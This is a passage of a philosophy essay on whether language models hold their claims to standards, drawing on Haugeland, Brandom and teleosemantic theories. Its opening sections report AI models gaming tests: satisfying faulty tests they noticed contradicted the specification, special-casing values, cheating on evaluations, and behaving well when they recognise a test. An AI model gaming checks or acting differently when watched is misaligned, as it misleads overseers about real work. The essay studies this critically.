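Failures to keep a standard are weaker evidence against commitment than they seem. Accountants who falsify a company's books usually understand bookkeeping well, and nobody concludes that their beliefs about money are not about money. Embezzlers often keep a private record of the true figures because they need to know how much they have taken, and they hold that record to the standards that the public one violates. Something similar could be true of a model that writes in its reasoning that a test contradicts the specification and then satisfies the test anyway. It has detected the violation, so it has the constitutive skill, and other interests may have overridden a standard that it would otherwise keep.

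This defence does not cover a model that games every task whenever it can, because such a model no longer holds anything to the standard in any of its practices. Similarly, an embezzler who was equally willing to invent figures in the private record would soon have no idea how much was missing. The rates above do not show gaming this uniform. They also do not settle whether a model that special-cases the number 7 for one user would keep to the specification if its own later work depended on getting 7 right.

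The corresponding objection to successes is that good conduct may be only a trained disposition. Training certainly shapes conduct. The Decoder's *every frontier ai model tested by britains safety institute tried to cheat* reports that every leading model the UK's AI Security Institute tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. The institute concluded that this behaviour depended substantially on how developers had trained each model, not just on how capable it was. Likewise, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that recent Claude models no longer showed the reward hacking that users had complained about in earlier ones.

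On the functional reading, however, commitment is a disposition, and a disposition produced by training is still real. People also acquire their standards through training. The objection has force only if training has produced a different disposition that looks the same in the tests, such as a habit of reporting clashes between tests and specifications. Sonnet 5.5 might be an example, since it behaved perfectly on Ozer and Nti's simple tasks but violated the specification in more than a fifth of Ghosh's harder ones. Whatever kept it honest in the first set did not carry over reliably to a similar one. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test, and OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

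How much a result should count depends on how differently a committed system and a merely well-drilled one would behave. Suppose that a committed system would report an impossible task 95% of the time in any domain. A system that has only learned to report faulty tests might do so 90% of the time in programming but 10% of the time in bookkeeping. An honest report in programming then favours commitment by a factor of

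0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

which is almost nothing. In bookkeeping the factor is

0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5

A failure is also more informative in bookkeeping than in programming. It counts against commitment by a factor of 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, in bookkeeping and 0.10 / 0.05, or 2, in programming. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning explains why further rounds of faulty coding tests would provide little evidence about commitment, especially once developers start training on them.

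### A pattern across new domains

The most informative domains would be those no developer could have prepared a system for. Researchers could invent a board game, or a cataloguing scheme for an imaginary museum, and explain its standards in a page or two. They could then look for all three marks in the same system. A user would insist that it accept an impossible position, first by merely repeating the demand and then by giving a good argument that it had misread the board. The system would also have an easy way to falsely record a win or a complete catalogue without any visible check catching it. Some tasks would have no solution, and the instructions would neither mention that possibility nor offer a way to stop.

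Caution could look like commitment in such tests, so they would need controls. Some solutions should look suspicious but be legal, since a system that holds to the standards of the game will use them and one that merely avoids anything odd will not. Researchers could also make a forbidden move legal halfway through. A system that was following the standard would start to play the move, whereas one that had only acquired an aversion to it would keep avoiding it. A few of the invented domains should also stop working, for instance because the museum keeps acquiring objects that the scheme cannot classify. A committed system would try to repair its catalogue entries for a while and then say that the scheme needed replacing.

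Asking a system what it would do is no substitute for observing what it does. When Ozer and Nti described workplace dilemmas to seven models and had them answer as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in only 1 of 700 answers. GPT-5.6 never chose it, even when told to imagine human impulses, but then cheated in 86% of the coding tasks. People's statements about their own honesty are often unreliable too, but a committed system should at least come close to doing what it says it would do.

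Evidence of commitment would be strongest if the three marks appeared together across many domains, changed when the standards changed, and stayed the same when only the wording changed. For several models, the present evidence points against commitment, because adding one sentence to the prompt could greatly change their behavior. The models that behaved well were tested on too few kinds of task to show whether they generally refuse to tolerate violations or only have a collection of good habits. They reported faulty tests, as a committed programmer would, but a developer who had read *ImpossibleBench* would also train them to do this.

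## Whether the standards belong to the system or to the people around it

Suppose a developer trains a model to report faulty tests, and the model then reports one. A sceptic can agree that this was the right thing to do and still say that the standard was the developer's. The sceptic can say the same about everything a trained system does, because developers choose the objective, people wrote the data and users interpret the output. On this view, any standard that makes the output right or wrong belongs to one of these groups and not to the system. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny that language models are autonomous agents, partly because a model doesn't generate its own norms or goals.

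### A pupil who learns chess

A child who learns chess doesn't create its norms either. Her aunt shows her the moves, praises legal ones and makes her take back the others. In the first week the child may keep the rook to rows and columns only because her aunt frowns if she doesn't, so it is fair to call the standard her aunt's. A year later the standard will probably be the child's own even though it came from her aunt, so the origin of a standard doesn't settle whose it is.

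The child can now use the standard against the person who taught it to her. If her aunt castles while in check, which the rules forbid, the child will object, even if her aunt is proud of the move. She will also take back an illegal move of her own that nobody else noticed. She may even find out that her aunt taught her a rule wrongly. Some people learn at home that a pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become only a piece the opponent has captured, when it can become a second queen. If the child reads the official rules and drops her aunt's version, she was trying to play chess, not just to please her aunt.

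Sambrotta (2026) points out in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* that training a model differs from this kind of teaching. Adults who correct a child treat her as having made a commitment that others can challenge, whereas training makes some sequences of words more probable than others. A child can also argue with a correction, but a network has no way to object when training on a faulty answer key pushes it towards an error.

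But infants can't argue with corrections either, so this doesn't show that a standard could never become the learner's own. Trained models can already recognise that the people grading them have made a mistake. In Ozer and Nti's experiments, the models that cheated usually noted in their reasoning that the test contradicted the specification, but satisfied the test anyway. To see whether a model would object to such a mistake, researchers could give it the written rules of a new game and train it with a grader that wrongly accepts one illegal move. If the model reported the grader's mistake and avoided the move even though the move earned a reward, it would be using the standard against its source.

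The point about users is different, because it concerns what gives the output a meaning now. A pupil alone with a board can discover that a bishop is on the wrong square without anyone interpreting what she does. An email a model drafts may need a reader to give it meaning, but an agent that works overnight also writes notes for its own later use. If a note gives the wrong location for a file, the agent will look in the wrong place whether or not a person reads the note. Its notes therefore have a use that doesn't depend on a user's interpretation, although the agent is still doing work that somebody else asked for.

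### Commitments and entitlements

Robert Brandom gives other people a larger role than teaching. On his account, a claim has content because of its place in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. Speakers keep track of what others have committed themselves to and whether they are entitled to those commitments, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

Suppose Ana tells Ben that the 8.15 train to Leeds is not running. Ben counts her as committed to that claim and to its consequences, including that the 8.15 won't get them there. She says she read it on the departure board, so he also counts her as entitled to the claim, and he can pass it on to somebody else on her authority. Then he notices that the board shows yesterday's date. Ana has lost her entitlement, but she is still committed to the claim until she withdraws it.

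Brandom thinks that creatures who cannot distinguish commitments from entitlements cannot say anything. He told Frápolli and Wischin (2019), in *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle*, that some apes can follow norms, but that he knew of no evidence that they track the two separately. He also thinks that every other use of language depends on assertion, so that nobody can order someone to shut the door unless they could also say that the door is shut.

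### Who has the last word

Haugeland wanted the objects being represented, not the community, to determine whether a representation is correct, so he thought social accounts of meaning worked for greetings but not for chess positions or planets.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), however, Brandom argued that nobody has the last word, not even the community. Every scorekeeper distinguishes between what a speaker takes to be true and what, in the scorekeeper's view, is true. If a whole village takes a poisonous mushroom to be harmless, a visitor who recognises the species can say of that mushroom that the villagers wrongly believe it is safe. The villagers have made similar remarks about other people, so they can understand that somebody might truly say this about all of them.

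That explains how people can have the idea of a mistake that everyone shares. Haugeland also wanted to know how they could discover such a mistake if no visitor came. On his account, the villagers could discover theirs if they held that harmless food does not regularly make people ill, and refused to ignore illnesses that followed eating the mushroom. Brandom can say much of this too, because he counts perceptual reports as moves in the practice, and these reports can be incompatible with what everybody has accepted.

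The two accounts are therefore closer than Haugeland's complaint suggests, but they disagree about what is essential. Brandom requires a practice with more than one participant. The conditions drawn from Haugeland don't require a second person, so someone alone could in principle meet them. A hundred people who kept careful score of each other would fail to meet them if they never gave up a shared claim because of what they found.

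This matters for AI agents that work in teams. Brandom told Frápolli and Wischin that a computer might join an existing human practice and use words that people have already made meaningful. He thought it would be much harder for a group of computers to give content to their messages to each other without human help, but he saw no reason in principle why either should be impossible. Haugeland would also ask whether anything the group came across could make it give up a claim that all its members accepted.

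### Language models as scorekeepers

In the same 2018 interview, Brandom described computers as "second-class members" of our community of speakers. He thought the main technical barrier to full membership was that new information can undo a good inference, as the date on the board undid Ana's. He wasn't sure that neural networks were suited to this kind of reasoning. Language models now do it routinely. If a user tells a chatbot that the board it relied on shows yesterday's date, it will usually withdraw its claim about the train.

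*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that models trigger scorekeeping in people but do none themselves. A user treats a model's answer as a commitment, asks what supports it and draws conclusions from it. According to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), when an answer claims more than the evidence supports, readers may use the overstated claim as a premise, but nobody will hold the model to account for what they conclude.

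Models keep some score, at least if scorekeeping shows in behaviour. A chatbot can point out that a user's new request conflicts with something the user said earlier. But models may keep score badly. In the experiment on city latitudes, Gemma often abandoned an answer it was unsure of because an adviser that was right only half the time disagreed, even though such an adviser could not entitle anyone to a conclusion.

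Muhammad used Brandom's terms to test an explanation by Claude, introducing a finding that conflicted with one of the explanation's premises. Claude stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but did not clearly take responsibility for the withdrawal. One explanation is far too little evidence for a general conclusion, but it illustrates how a model might replace a claim with a better one without treating itself as answerable for the old one.

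Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, describes this as the difference between responding to norms and owning them. A model's statement that Paris is the capital of France supports some conclusions and rules out others, and the model will adjust it when challenged. Leighton thinks this is enough to take part in a linguistic practice but not to own its norms, which would require the model to treat its claims as commitments for which others can hold it accountable.

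The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a similar position, which Belshaw summarises in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"*. Wolfendale points out that people can talk meaningfully about black holes without having observed one, because they rely on experts, and models might similarly pick up content from human language. He compares what models produce to rumours. A rumour may reach a listener in a form nobody intended, but the listener can still understand it, doubt it and trace it back. In his view, people differ from current models because others can ask them for their reasons and so reshape their views. The rumour comparison fits a single output better than a chatbot, since a chatbot gives reasons when asked and can revise its answer for the rest of the conversation.

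Ryan Simonelli's "Sapience without sentience" (2026) makes a more favourable case for machines. Sapience is Brandom's term for conceptual understanding, and sentience is the awareness that animals have of their surroundings. If understanding a concept consists in knowing what follows from applying it, what is incompatible with it and what would justify it, the definition does not include feeling or sensation. Somebody blind from birth can know that scarlet things are red and that nothing is scarlet and green all over. A model might similarly acquire understanding from language without having experiences. Brandom himself denies that understanding presupposes sentience, and Marchettoni's *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (2025) argues that any AI system able to play the game of giving and asking for reasons belongs in that space. Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) goes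 further and calls ChatGPT a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

Sambrotta objects that models, besides lacking sentience, cannot be committed or entitled to anything, because training has given them only statistical norms about which words go together. But on Brandom's account, being committed depends partly on whether others treat one as committed, so a model's status depends on what people do as well as on how it works. Being treated as committed is not enough, though. If people held a parrot to its word, it would still not keep track of their commitments.

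In *Personhood and AI*, Browning (2024) argues that models, however sophisticated, do not answer for what they say. On his account, a person is autonomous, responsive to norms and culpable for what they do. He cites models' dishonesty, inconsistency and offensiveness as evidence that they are not persons in this sense. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because plenty of people have the same failings and others often hold them culpable for them.

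What happens after a complaint gives Browning's conclusion better support. A colleague who gives false directions will get complaints and may be more careful next time. A chatbot may apologise to a user who complains, but the complaint usually doesn't change what it tells the next user. Developers can retrain the model, but then they have answered the complaint, not the model, as parents do when they pay for a window their child has broken. An agent that kept a record of its mistakes and consulted it would be easier to hold to account.

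### Assertion and respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present-day models cannot even make assertions, because people do not owe them the respect that conversation involves. His premise about models is his version of Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn. Somewhat shortened, the argument is:

1. Cooperative speakers must have discursive respect, which is a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly.
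2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do.
4. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

Almotahari supports the second premise by considering what people owe each other. If two people work together and one shows the other respect, the other ought to return it, since otherwise they would be free riding. Someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes the chatbot nothing. He concludes that the chatbot has no respect for the user, because if it had, the user would owe it respect in return.

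This inference is doubtful. He defines respect as a disposition, without mentioning whether anyone can harm the thing that has it. But he suggests that nobody owes a chatbot respect because it can't suffer the harm that disrespect does to people, such as feeling small. If that is the reason, closing the tab would wrong nobody even if the chatbot had a perfect disposition to get things right for its users. The absence of an obligation would then show only that the chatbot can't suffer this harm.

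Almotahari would reply that nothing can play the role of respect in a conversation unless it obliges the listener to respect the speaker in return. The third premise, though, is about how listeners gain knowledge. A speaker's care in getting things right helps explain how they do, but the listener's obligation to the speaker doesn't seem to.

His treatment of children raises another difficulty. He accepts that an adult can have discursive respect for a very young child without the child owing any in return. He says this is not a normal cooperative conversation, one sign being that people don't expect a toddler's remarks to carry the usual implications. By that measure, talking to a chatbot is much more like an ordinary conversation. If a driver who has run out of petrol asks a chatbot for help and it replies that there is a garage round the corner, the driver will take it to mean that the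 garage is open.

Almotahari extends the argument from assertion to understanding with a comparison from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Someone who could sort finished chess games into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, would not understand what winning is. Similarly, understanding what it is for a sentence to be true requires knowing how to aim at truth when making assertions. According to Almotahari, this takes discursive respect, so models lack that understanding too. But someone can aim at truth without caring about listeners. A naturalist who never shows anyone her notebooks may still hold every beetle in them to strict standards. So even if models could not assert anything, it would not follow that they fail Haugeland's conditions.

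### Borrowed reference

Some philosophers think a model's words can refer to things even if the model has no intentions or standards. They often start from Saul Kripke's account of names. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb can still refer to Einstein, because they got the name from other speakers, in a chain that leads back to him. Steffen Koch argues that models inherit the reference of names from their training texts in the same way.

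Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, replies that training uses the texts only as data about which words follow which, so the system doesn't learn from the people who wrote them, just as someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books doesn't learn from the philosophers. Wheeler attributes reference to the designers' intentions instead. He imagines sharing an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel, and both receiving messages from the same bank. No employee has either man in mind when the bank's computer writes to "Samuel", but the name still refers to one of them because the bank and its customers set up the system for that purpose. Designers likewise built ChatGPT to produce true answers, and Wheeler thinks that its names refer when the design succeeds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, accept neither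 explanation. They argue that meaning requires a speaker with the right intentions, and that deferring to other people's usage can't replace those intentions.

Koch's and Wheeler's accounts provide only derived intentionality. Wheeler says that if a duplicate of a model came into existence by accident, with no training on human writing, it would not produce truths. The duplicate would run exactly as the original does, so the difference has to come from the people behind the original. The drink machine in Panama is a similar case, since its owners determined what counted as a mistake.

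People inherit names too, so inheritance alone can't make a model's reference derived. But someone who says that Einstein invented the atomic bomb is trying to say something true about him, and will normally take it back on learning that he didn't. Koch's and Wheeler's accounts explain which person a name picks out without requiring the model to hold its claims about that person to any standard. A model might also hold its claims to a standard, but it would then have more than borrowed reference.

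Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a problem for the view that models only transmit content from people, as libraries do. New sentences can inherit their meaning from familiar words, but a model can also introduce a name for something nobody has named. Suppose an agent finds a recurring fault in a laboratory's instruments, calls it "the Tuesday drift" and uses that name in its notes for weeks. No earlier text used the name for this fault, and no designer had the fault in mind. Wheeler could compare this with the bank's messages, since the designers intended the agent to name things when necessary.

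Lederman and Mahowald note that the name would be easier to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions of its own. Philosophers who think that a system has such attitudes whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well can accept this. Haugeland would require more evidence, such as evidence that the agent would stop using the name if it discovered that two unrelated faults had caused the readings.

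### A person and a model together

A model that fails the conditions might still be part of something that meets them. *Denotation Without Answerability*, by anotherpanacea, discusses a lawyer named Lee, whose brief cited Matter of Bourguignon, a case that a language model had invented. Lee was answerable for the citation because she was a member of the bar and had not checked that the case existed, while the model held no such position. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) draw on Brandom to argue that a machine's outputs can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

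Accepting responsibility is not enough for Haugeland, however. Lee was responsible for the brief as soon as she filed it, but somebody still had to check the law reports to discover that the case was invented. A model connected to a database of cases could have done so, and anotherpanacea suggests that such a model may belong to a larger system that the world can correct.

A model could go through thousands of bookkeeping entries, find that the totals differ by £540 and suggest that a £270 credit is on the wrong side. The bookkeeper would check the invoice and insist on correcting the entry. Together they would have the skills and the commitment, even if the bookkeeper could never have read all the entries herself. The pair would also meet Adams and Maher's criterion, since the pair as a whole would take responsibility for the entries. Barandiaran and Almendros think that combining a person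 with a model can produce a form of agency that goes beyond tool use.

The arrangement fails if the bookkeeper approves every suggestion but can't tell when the model is wrong. She may care a great deal about the books, but her caring would no longer affect what goes into them. Like a mathematician who relies on a proof checker, she needs a way to find out if the instrument is faulty, such as tracing a sample of entries back to the invoices.

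The model might also be the one that keeps the standard. A bookkeeper who wants to go home could tell it to add an invented credit of £540, and the model could refuse and keep looking for the error. The bookkeeper would still be accountable to the employer and the tax authorities, but the books would be right because the model refused.

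## Whether representation needs constitutive conditions at all

A bookkeeper knows that an invented credit breaks a rule, but most creatures that seem to think about things don't know any rules like that. If a baby's state is about the rattle it reaches for, and a jay's is about the acorn it buried and goes back for, then a state can be about an object without anyone holding that object to standards. It would then matter much less whether trained systems meet Haugeland's conditions.

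### Infants and animals

Haugeland replied that such states are only ersatz. Calling them ersatz is just a label unless the jay lacks something important, and he proposed that it lacks the ability to find out that it has been wrong about an object. If the acorn is gone, the jay looks elsewhere, but in his view it does not conclude that an earlier finding was mistaken.

Infants are a harder case for him, because they respond to violations. In experiments in the 1980s, babies of about five months looked longer when a screen seemed to swing straight through a solid box than when it stopped at the box. Unfamiliarity alone might explain this, but it does not easily explain a 2015 experiment by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson. Some eleven-month-olds saw a toy seem to pass through a wall, and others saw a toy seem to float. When given the toy to play with, those who had seen it pass through the wall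 tended to bang it, which would test whether it was solid, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it, which would test whether it would fall.

This falls short of commitment, since nothing in the experiment shows that the babies doubted what they saw or could have given up a standard. But they noticed a conflict and investigated it, which the bird that avoids yellow butterflies does not do.

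The difference therefore seems to be at least partly one of degree. Creatures can vary in how many findings they compare and how long they look for a fault before giving up. Even doubt about one's own perception develops gradually, since a child may learn to distrust how a stick looks in water long before distrusting a memory. Haugeland could accept this and still insist on a difference in kind, because children learn Greek gradually, yet people who speak Greek can do something that others can't. But if the conditions come gradually, some creatures meet them in part, and the word "ersatz" hides large differences among them. A trained system might also meet them in part.

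### A natural history of standards

If holding objects to standards is a natural ability, it must have a natural history. Rouse (2015) argues in *Articulating the World* that a scientific view of the world would defeat itself if it could not explain, as a natural phenomenon, how people came to understand things scientifically. He starts from niche construction and rejects the usual approach, which starts from the functions of representations in the head. In niche construction, organisms change their surroundings, and the changed surroundings then favour different traits in their descendants. Beavers do this by building dams. Rouse thinks people have done it with language and scientific practice, which are part of the surroundings children grow up in.

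Fuentealba Rivas (2021), in *La teoría de construcción de nicho y John Haugeland*, describes how this might have happened. A monkey's alarm call is a response to a danger that is present. Early human ancestors may have needed to summon distant groups, and so begun to call about things further away. Once a group relied on such calls, its young would do better if they paid attention to voices. Rouse calls the resulting ability to attend to what a symbol indicates, instead of what is in front of one's eyes, "symbolic displacement".

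Rouse's main evidence from other species is Kanzi, a bonobo whose mother had great difficulty learning the symbols researchers tried to teach her. Kanzi was present only because he was too young to leave her, but he learned many of the symbols and combined them in new ways, at about the level of a two-and-a-half-year-old child. Rouse infers that other apes share the underlying ability, and that it develops only if they meet symbols before their senses come to dominate their attention. One ape is not much evidence, and researchers disagree about how to interpret Kanzi's behaviour.

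The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives a similar account of skills. Once adults took children with them to look for food, the children could learn by joining in, and they played with toy versions of the adults' tools. Nobody had to plan any teaching, and no sudden genetic change had to come first.

Fuentealba Rivas argues that Haugeland's account and niche construction complete each other. Haugeland supposed that people naturally imitate one another and correct those who do it badly. This avoids a regress in which a child would need to follow a rule to learn its first rule. But imitation and correction alone produce only norms like those of a traditional dance, which a community as a whole cannot get wrong. Niche construction explains how people came to correct each other and to communicate about absent things, while Haugeland explains how the things themselves can show that a whole community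 is wrong. In 2011, for example, a team of physicists measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Most physicists doubted the measurement because they held particles to the standard that nothing travels faster than light, and the team eventually found a badly connected cable.

Holding objects to standards may not depend on language, though language plays a large part in this history. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, rejects the assumption, which he attributes to Brandom and others, that having a concept means having mastered a word. He adopts Elisabeth Camp's proposal that concepts are representations a creature can recombine systematically and spontaneously. An animal that combined what it knew about sticks with what it knew about holes to solve a new problem would have concepts, even without words. Temple recognises that Camp's proposal does not explain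 what is distinctive about human reason, so he adds Haugeland's account of objectivity. On the resulting account, a creature first has representations, then concepts, and finally the ability to think about its own thinking.

A good answer to the objection about infants and animals is that they represent objects, and some of them have concepts, while Haugeland's conditions describe a later achievement. But then the simplest representations must be about things for some reason that does not involve standards.

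### Function as a source of error

Teleological (or teleosemantic) theories, the main rival to Haugeland's view, supply such a reason. They hold that a state represents what it has the function of tracking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories are mainly about original intentionality, so they compete directly with Haugeland's account.

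Many versions begin with information. A state carries information about something, F, if F is more likely when the state occurs:

P(F | state) > P(F)

Smoke carries information about fire in this sense, but smoke without a fire is not a mistake. Functions make mistakes possible. Hearts exist because they pump blood, so a heart that stops pumping fails to perform its function. Similarly, suppose frogs have a certain visual state because their ancestors caught flies when flies caused it. The state then has the function of tracking flies, so a frog misrepresents a pellet when the pellet causes that state.

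However, it is hard to say exactly what the function is. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, lists three proposals for what the frog's state means: that there is a fly, that there is food, or that there is something small, dark and moving. On the last proposal, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. The disjunction problem has therefore not entirely gone away.

Piccinini thinks that nervous systems, by constantly interacting with their surroundings, get content that is determinate enough and not derived from anyone else. They build a simulation of the body and the world, use it to guide movement, and correct it by what happens next. He offers this as an account of basic representations and leaves beliefs that are true or false in the full sense for further work. Someone could accept his account and still think that beliefs require something like Haugeland's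 conditions.

### Functions that come from training

Fred Dretske's version of the theory suits trained systems because it relies on learning instead of evolution. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Dretske required three things:

1. An internal state of the bird correlates with red pellets.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
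3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

The bird's state then has the job of indicating red pellets, and its pecking is an action that the state's content helps to explain.

Butlin points out that AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into a thousand categories, also meets these conditions. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training strengthened the link from that pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation. On Dretske's account, AlexNet would therefore both represent pandas and be an agent. Butlin denies that it is an agent, because he thinks that AlexNet, like a heart, has a function but no goals.

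His explanation is that AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the system receives the right answer for each input and its output does not affect what it sees next. In reinforcement learning, each action changes the situation and may lead to reward only later. Butlin's example is DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. It estimates the value Q of taking an action a in a situation s, and after each action it adjusts the estimate in proportion to

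R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that pulling a lever scores nothing but opens a door to a coin worth 10 points. If the system has already learned the coin's value, γ is 0.9 and the lever's estimated value is still zero, the result for the lever is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The system raises its estimate for the lever and comes to pull it because of what pulling it leads to. Butlin calls systems that learn in this way agents with goals.

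On this account, what a system is depends on its history. A second network trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves could play identically without having goals. On the functional reading of commitment, by contrast, two systems that would respond to every violation in the same way are equally committed, however they came to do so.

Butlin concluded in 2022 that a model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because during training its outputs do not affect its later inputs. By the same test, agents that developers have since trained by reinforcement learning have goals.

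Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the same idea to what models represent. Training keeps changes that reduce the loss, much as natural selection keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. Parameter changes aren't random, as mutations are, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this doesn't affect whether the process creates functions. The Othello network came to record the board because the record helped it predict moves. If the record shows a black disc where the game has a white one, the network has misrepresented the board, whether or not anyone interprets the record.

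As with the frog, it isn't clear exactly what such a state has the function of tracking. When learning new tasks, Othello networks tend to confuse boards that have the same legal moves, so the record's function may be to track those moves rather than the discs.

The problem is worse for text. Many people have written that Napoleon was unusually short, although he was about average height for his time. A model trained to predict what people write will predict more accurately if it repeats the myth. If its internal state has the function of tracking what people say, the state has performed that function correctly. It is in error only if its function is to track Napoleon's actual height. Further training that rewards true answers would favour the latter function, but only to the extent that the graders know the truth.

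In 2024, Jumbly Grindrod applied Ruth Millikan's theory to a model's words instead of its internal states. Millikan held that a word gets its function from what earlier uses of it did for speakers and listeners, which explains why people kept using it. For example, people keep using the name "Napoleon" partly because it lets them tell each other things about him. A language model reproduces words from this history, so Grindrod argues that its words can be meaningful even if it has no thoughts. On this view, the sentence about Napoleon's height is false. But the standard that makes it false comes from human speakers, so the model's words have derived intentionality, as they do on the accounts of borrowed reference.

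### When everyone is wrong

*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes Haugeland's demand that people be able to report on objects properly and "still get their objects wrong". This demand is also an objection to all such theories, because if a state is correct whenever it does its job properly in normal conditions, these errors should be impossible. Yet for thousands of years, astronomers with healthy eyes watched clear skies and wrongly concluded that the sun goes round the earth, although nothing in them had malfunctioned and the conditions were normal.

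A defender of functions can point out that a state's past settles what it is for, so a whole population can fail in the present. Sea turtles eat plastic bags that look like jellyfish. If bags replaced every jellyfish, every turtle would be wrong every time. Millikan added that even in the past, a state need only have succeeded often enough. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn each other, and most of the slaps could be false alarms as long as the others saved enough beavers. But this does not cover the astronomers, because the sun never went round the earth, so no one ever benefited from believing correctly that it did.

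A better answer relies on recombination. The angle of a honeybee's dance tells other bees the direction of food, and its length tells them the distance. Natural selection favoured this system of correspondences rather than each separate dance, so a dance can stand for a place that no bee has ever visited. Similarly, if people can combine a representation of the sun with a representation of going round something, the meanings of the parts determine what the combination means, even if nobody has ever used it correctly. A belief can therefore be false every time anyone holds it, even though everything in the believers is working as it should.

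I think this answers Haugeland's objection as he stated it.

It does not explain how anyone discovers the mistake. A honeybee colony whose dancers always sent it to the wrong place would starve without discovering that the dances were false. Astronomers discovered their mistake because they kept comparing findings that could not all be true. In 1610, for instance, Galileo saw Venus go through phases that were impossible in Ptolemy's arrangement of the planets, though possible in some other earth-centered schemes.

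Haugeland could insist that a falsehood the bees can never detect exists only in our description of them. But a heart can malfunction even though it cannot detect the malfunction, and it is unclear why a representation should be different. The two theories are better seen as explaining different things. Functions explain how a state can be wrong, as in the errors Toribio calls mindless, while Haugeland's conditions explain how a thinker can find the error and take responsibility for it.

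### Attributing beliefs and goals

Cappelen and Dever start from ordinary observations, such as "ChatGPT answered the question," rather than from functions or standards. Mental abilities come in connected groups. Someone who answers a question, for example, normally understands it and has beliefs about the answer. By following such connections, they conclude that ChatGPT has a complete set of cognitive abilities.

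They accuse sceptics of two common fallacies. One, which resembles the redescription fallacy, is to infer that a model is just a text predictor because it predicts text. A van Gogh painting consists of pigment and oil, but it is more than that. The other is to treat poor performance as proof that a system has no mind. Small children make things up and walk away from conversations, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts.

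Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend the weaker view that it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires to a system that seems to have them, unless there is a specific reason not to. A model's failure to count the letters in "strawberry" is not a good reason, because the model may receive the word as three tokens and have no direct access to its letters. They compare this to a problem with perception. They are more cautious about attributing consciousness, which requires more than beliefs and desires do.

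People's impressions can mislead them, though. In the 1960s, users credited the simple chatbot ELIZA with understanding. Cappelen and Dever reply that this impression soon wears off with ELIZA but lasts with current models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. Evidence about what happens inside a model is useful because it does not depend on users' impressions.

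Goldstein and Levinstein collect such evidence. They ask whether training gives a model's states a function, and also whether those states carry information, affect the output, support sensible reasoning and share the structure of what they represent. In one experiment on structure, researchers showed GPT-3, which had learned only from text, how some reds correspond to numbers for red, green and blue light. GPT-3 could then match other numbers to names for blues. The researchers also rotated the colour scheme to check that the model was not just recalling familiar pairs. In another experiment, probes recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from the activity of Llama 2 models. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world.

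Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker holds that to want something is to be disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Coding agents seem to fit this, since they make plans, test the results and try something else when a plan fails. But their goals come from a user's instructions, many of them start each session with no memory of the last, and a small change of wording can greatly change what they do, as in the experiments where one added sentence stopped models from cheating. One possible response is that each conversation involves a different agent with its own goals. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether these systems have beliefs and desires.

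Even this approach may need a mild version of Haugeland's requirement. Grace Helton has argued that believing something requires being able to give it up in response to strong evidence against it. If she is right, a state that no evidence could change would not be a belief, even if it were useful to describe it as one. Her condition is much weaker than commitment, since it does not require anyone to look for the evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to Helton that models can revise their claims within a conversation.

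### Outputs without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that meaning requires a speaker with the right intentions, reach the opposite conclusion about a model's words.

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend this to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else. For Sita to have the intention, her thought about the animal only has to explain why she said what she did. The intention need not be conscious or deliberate.

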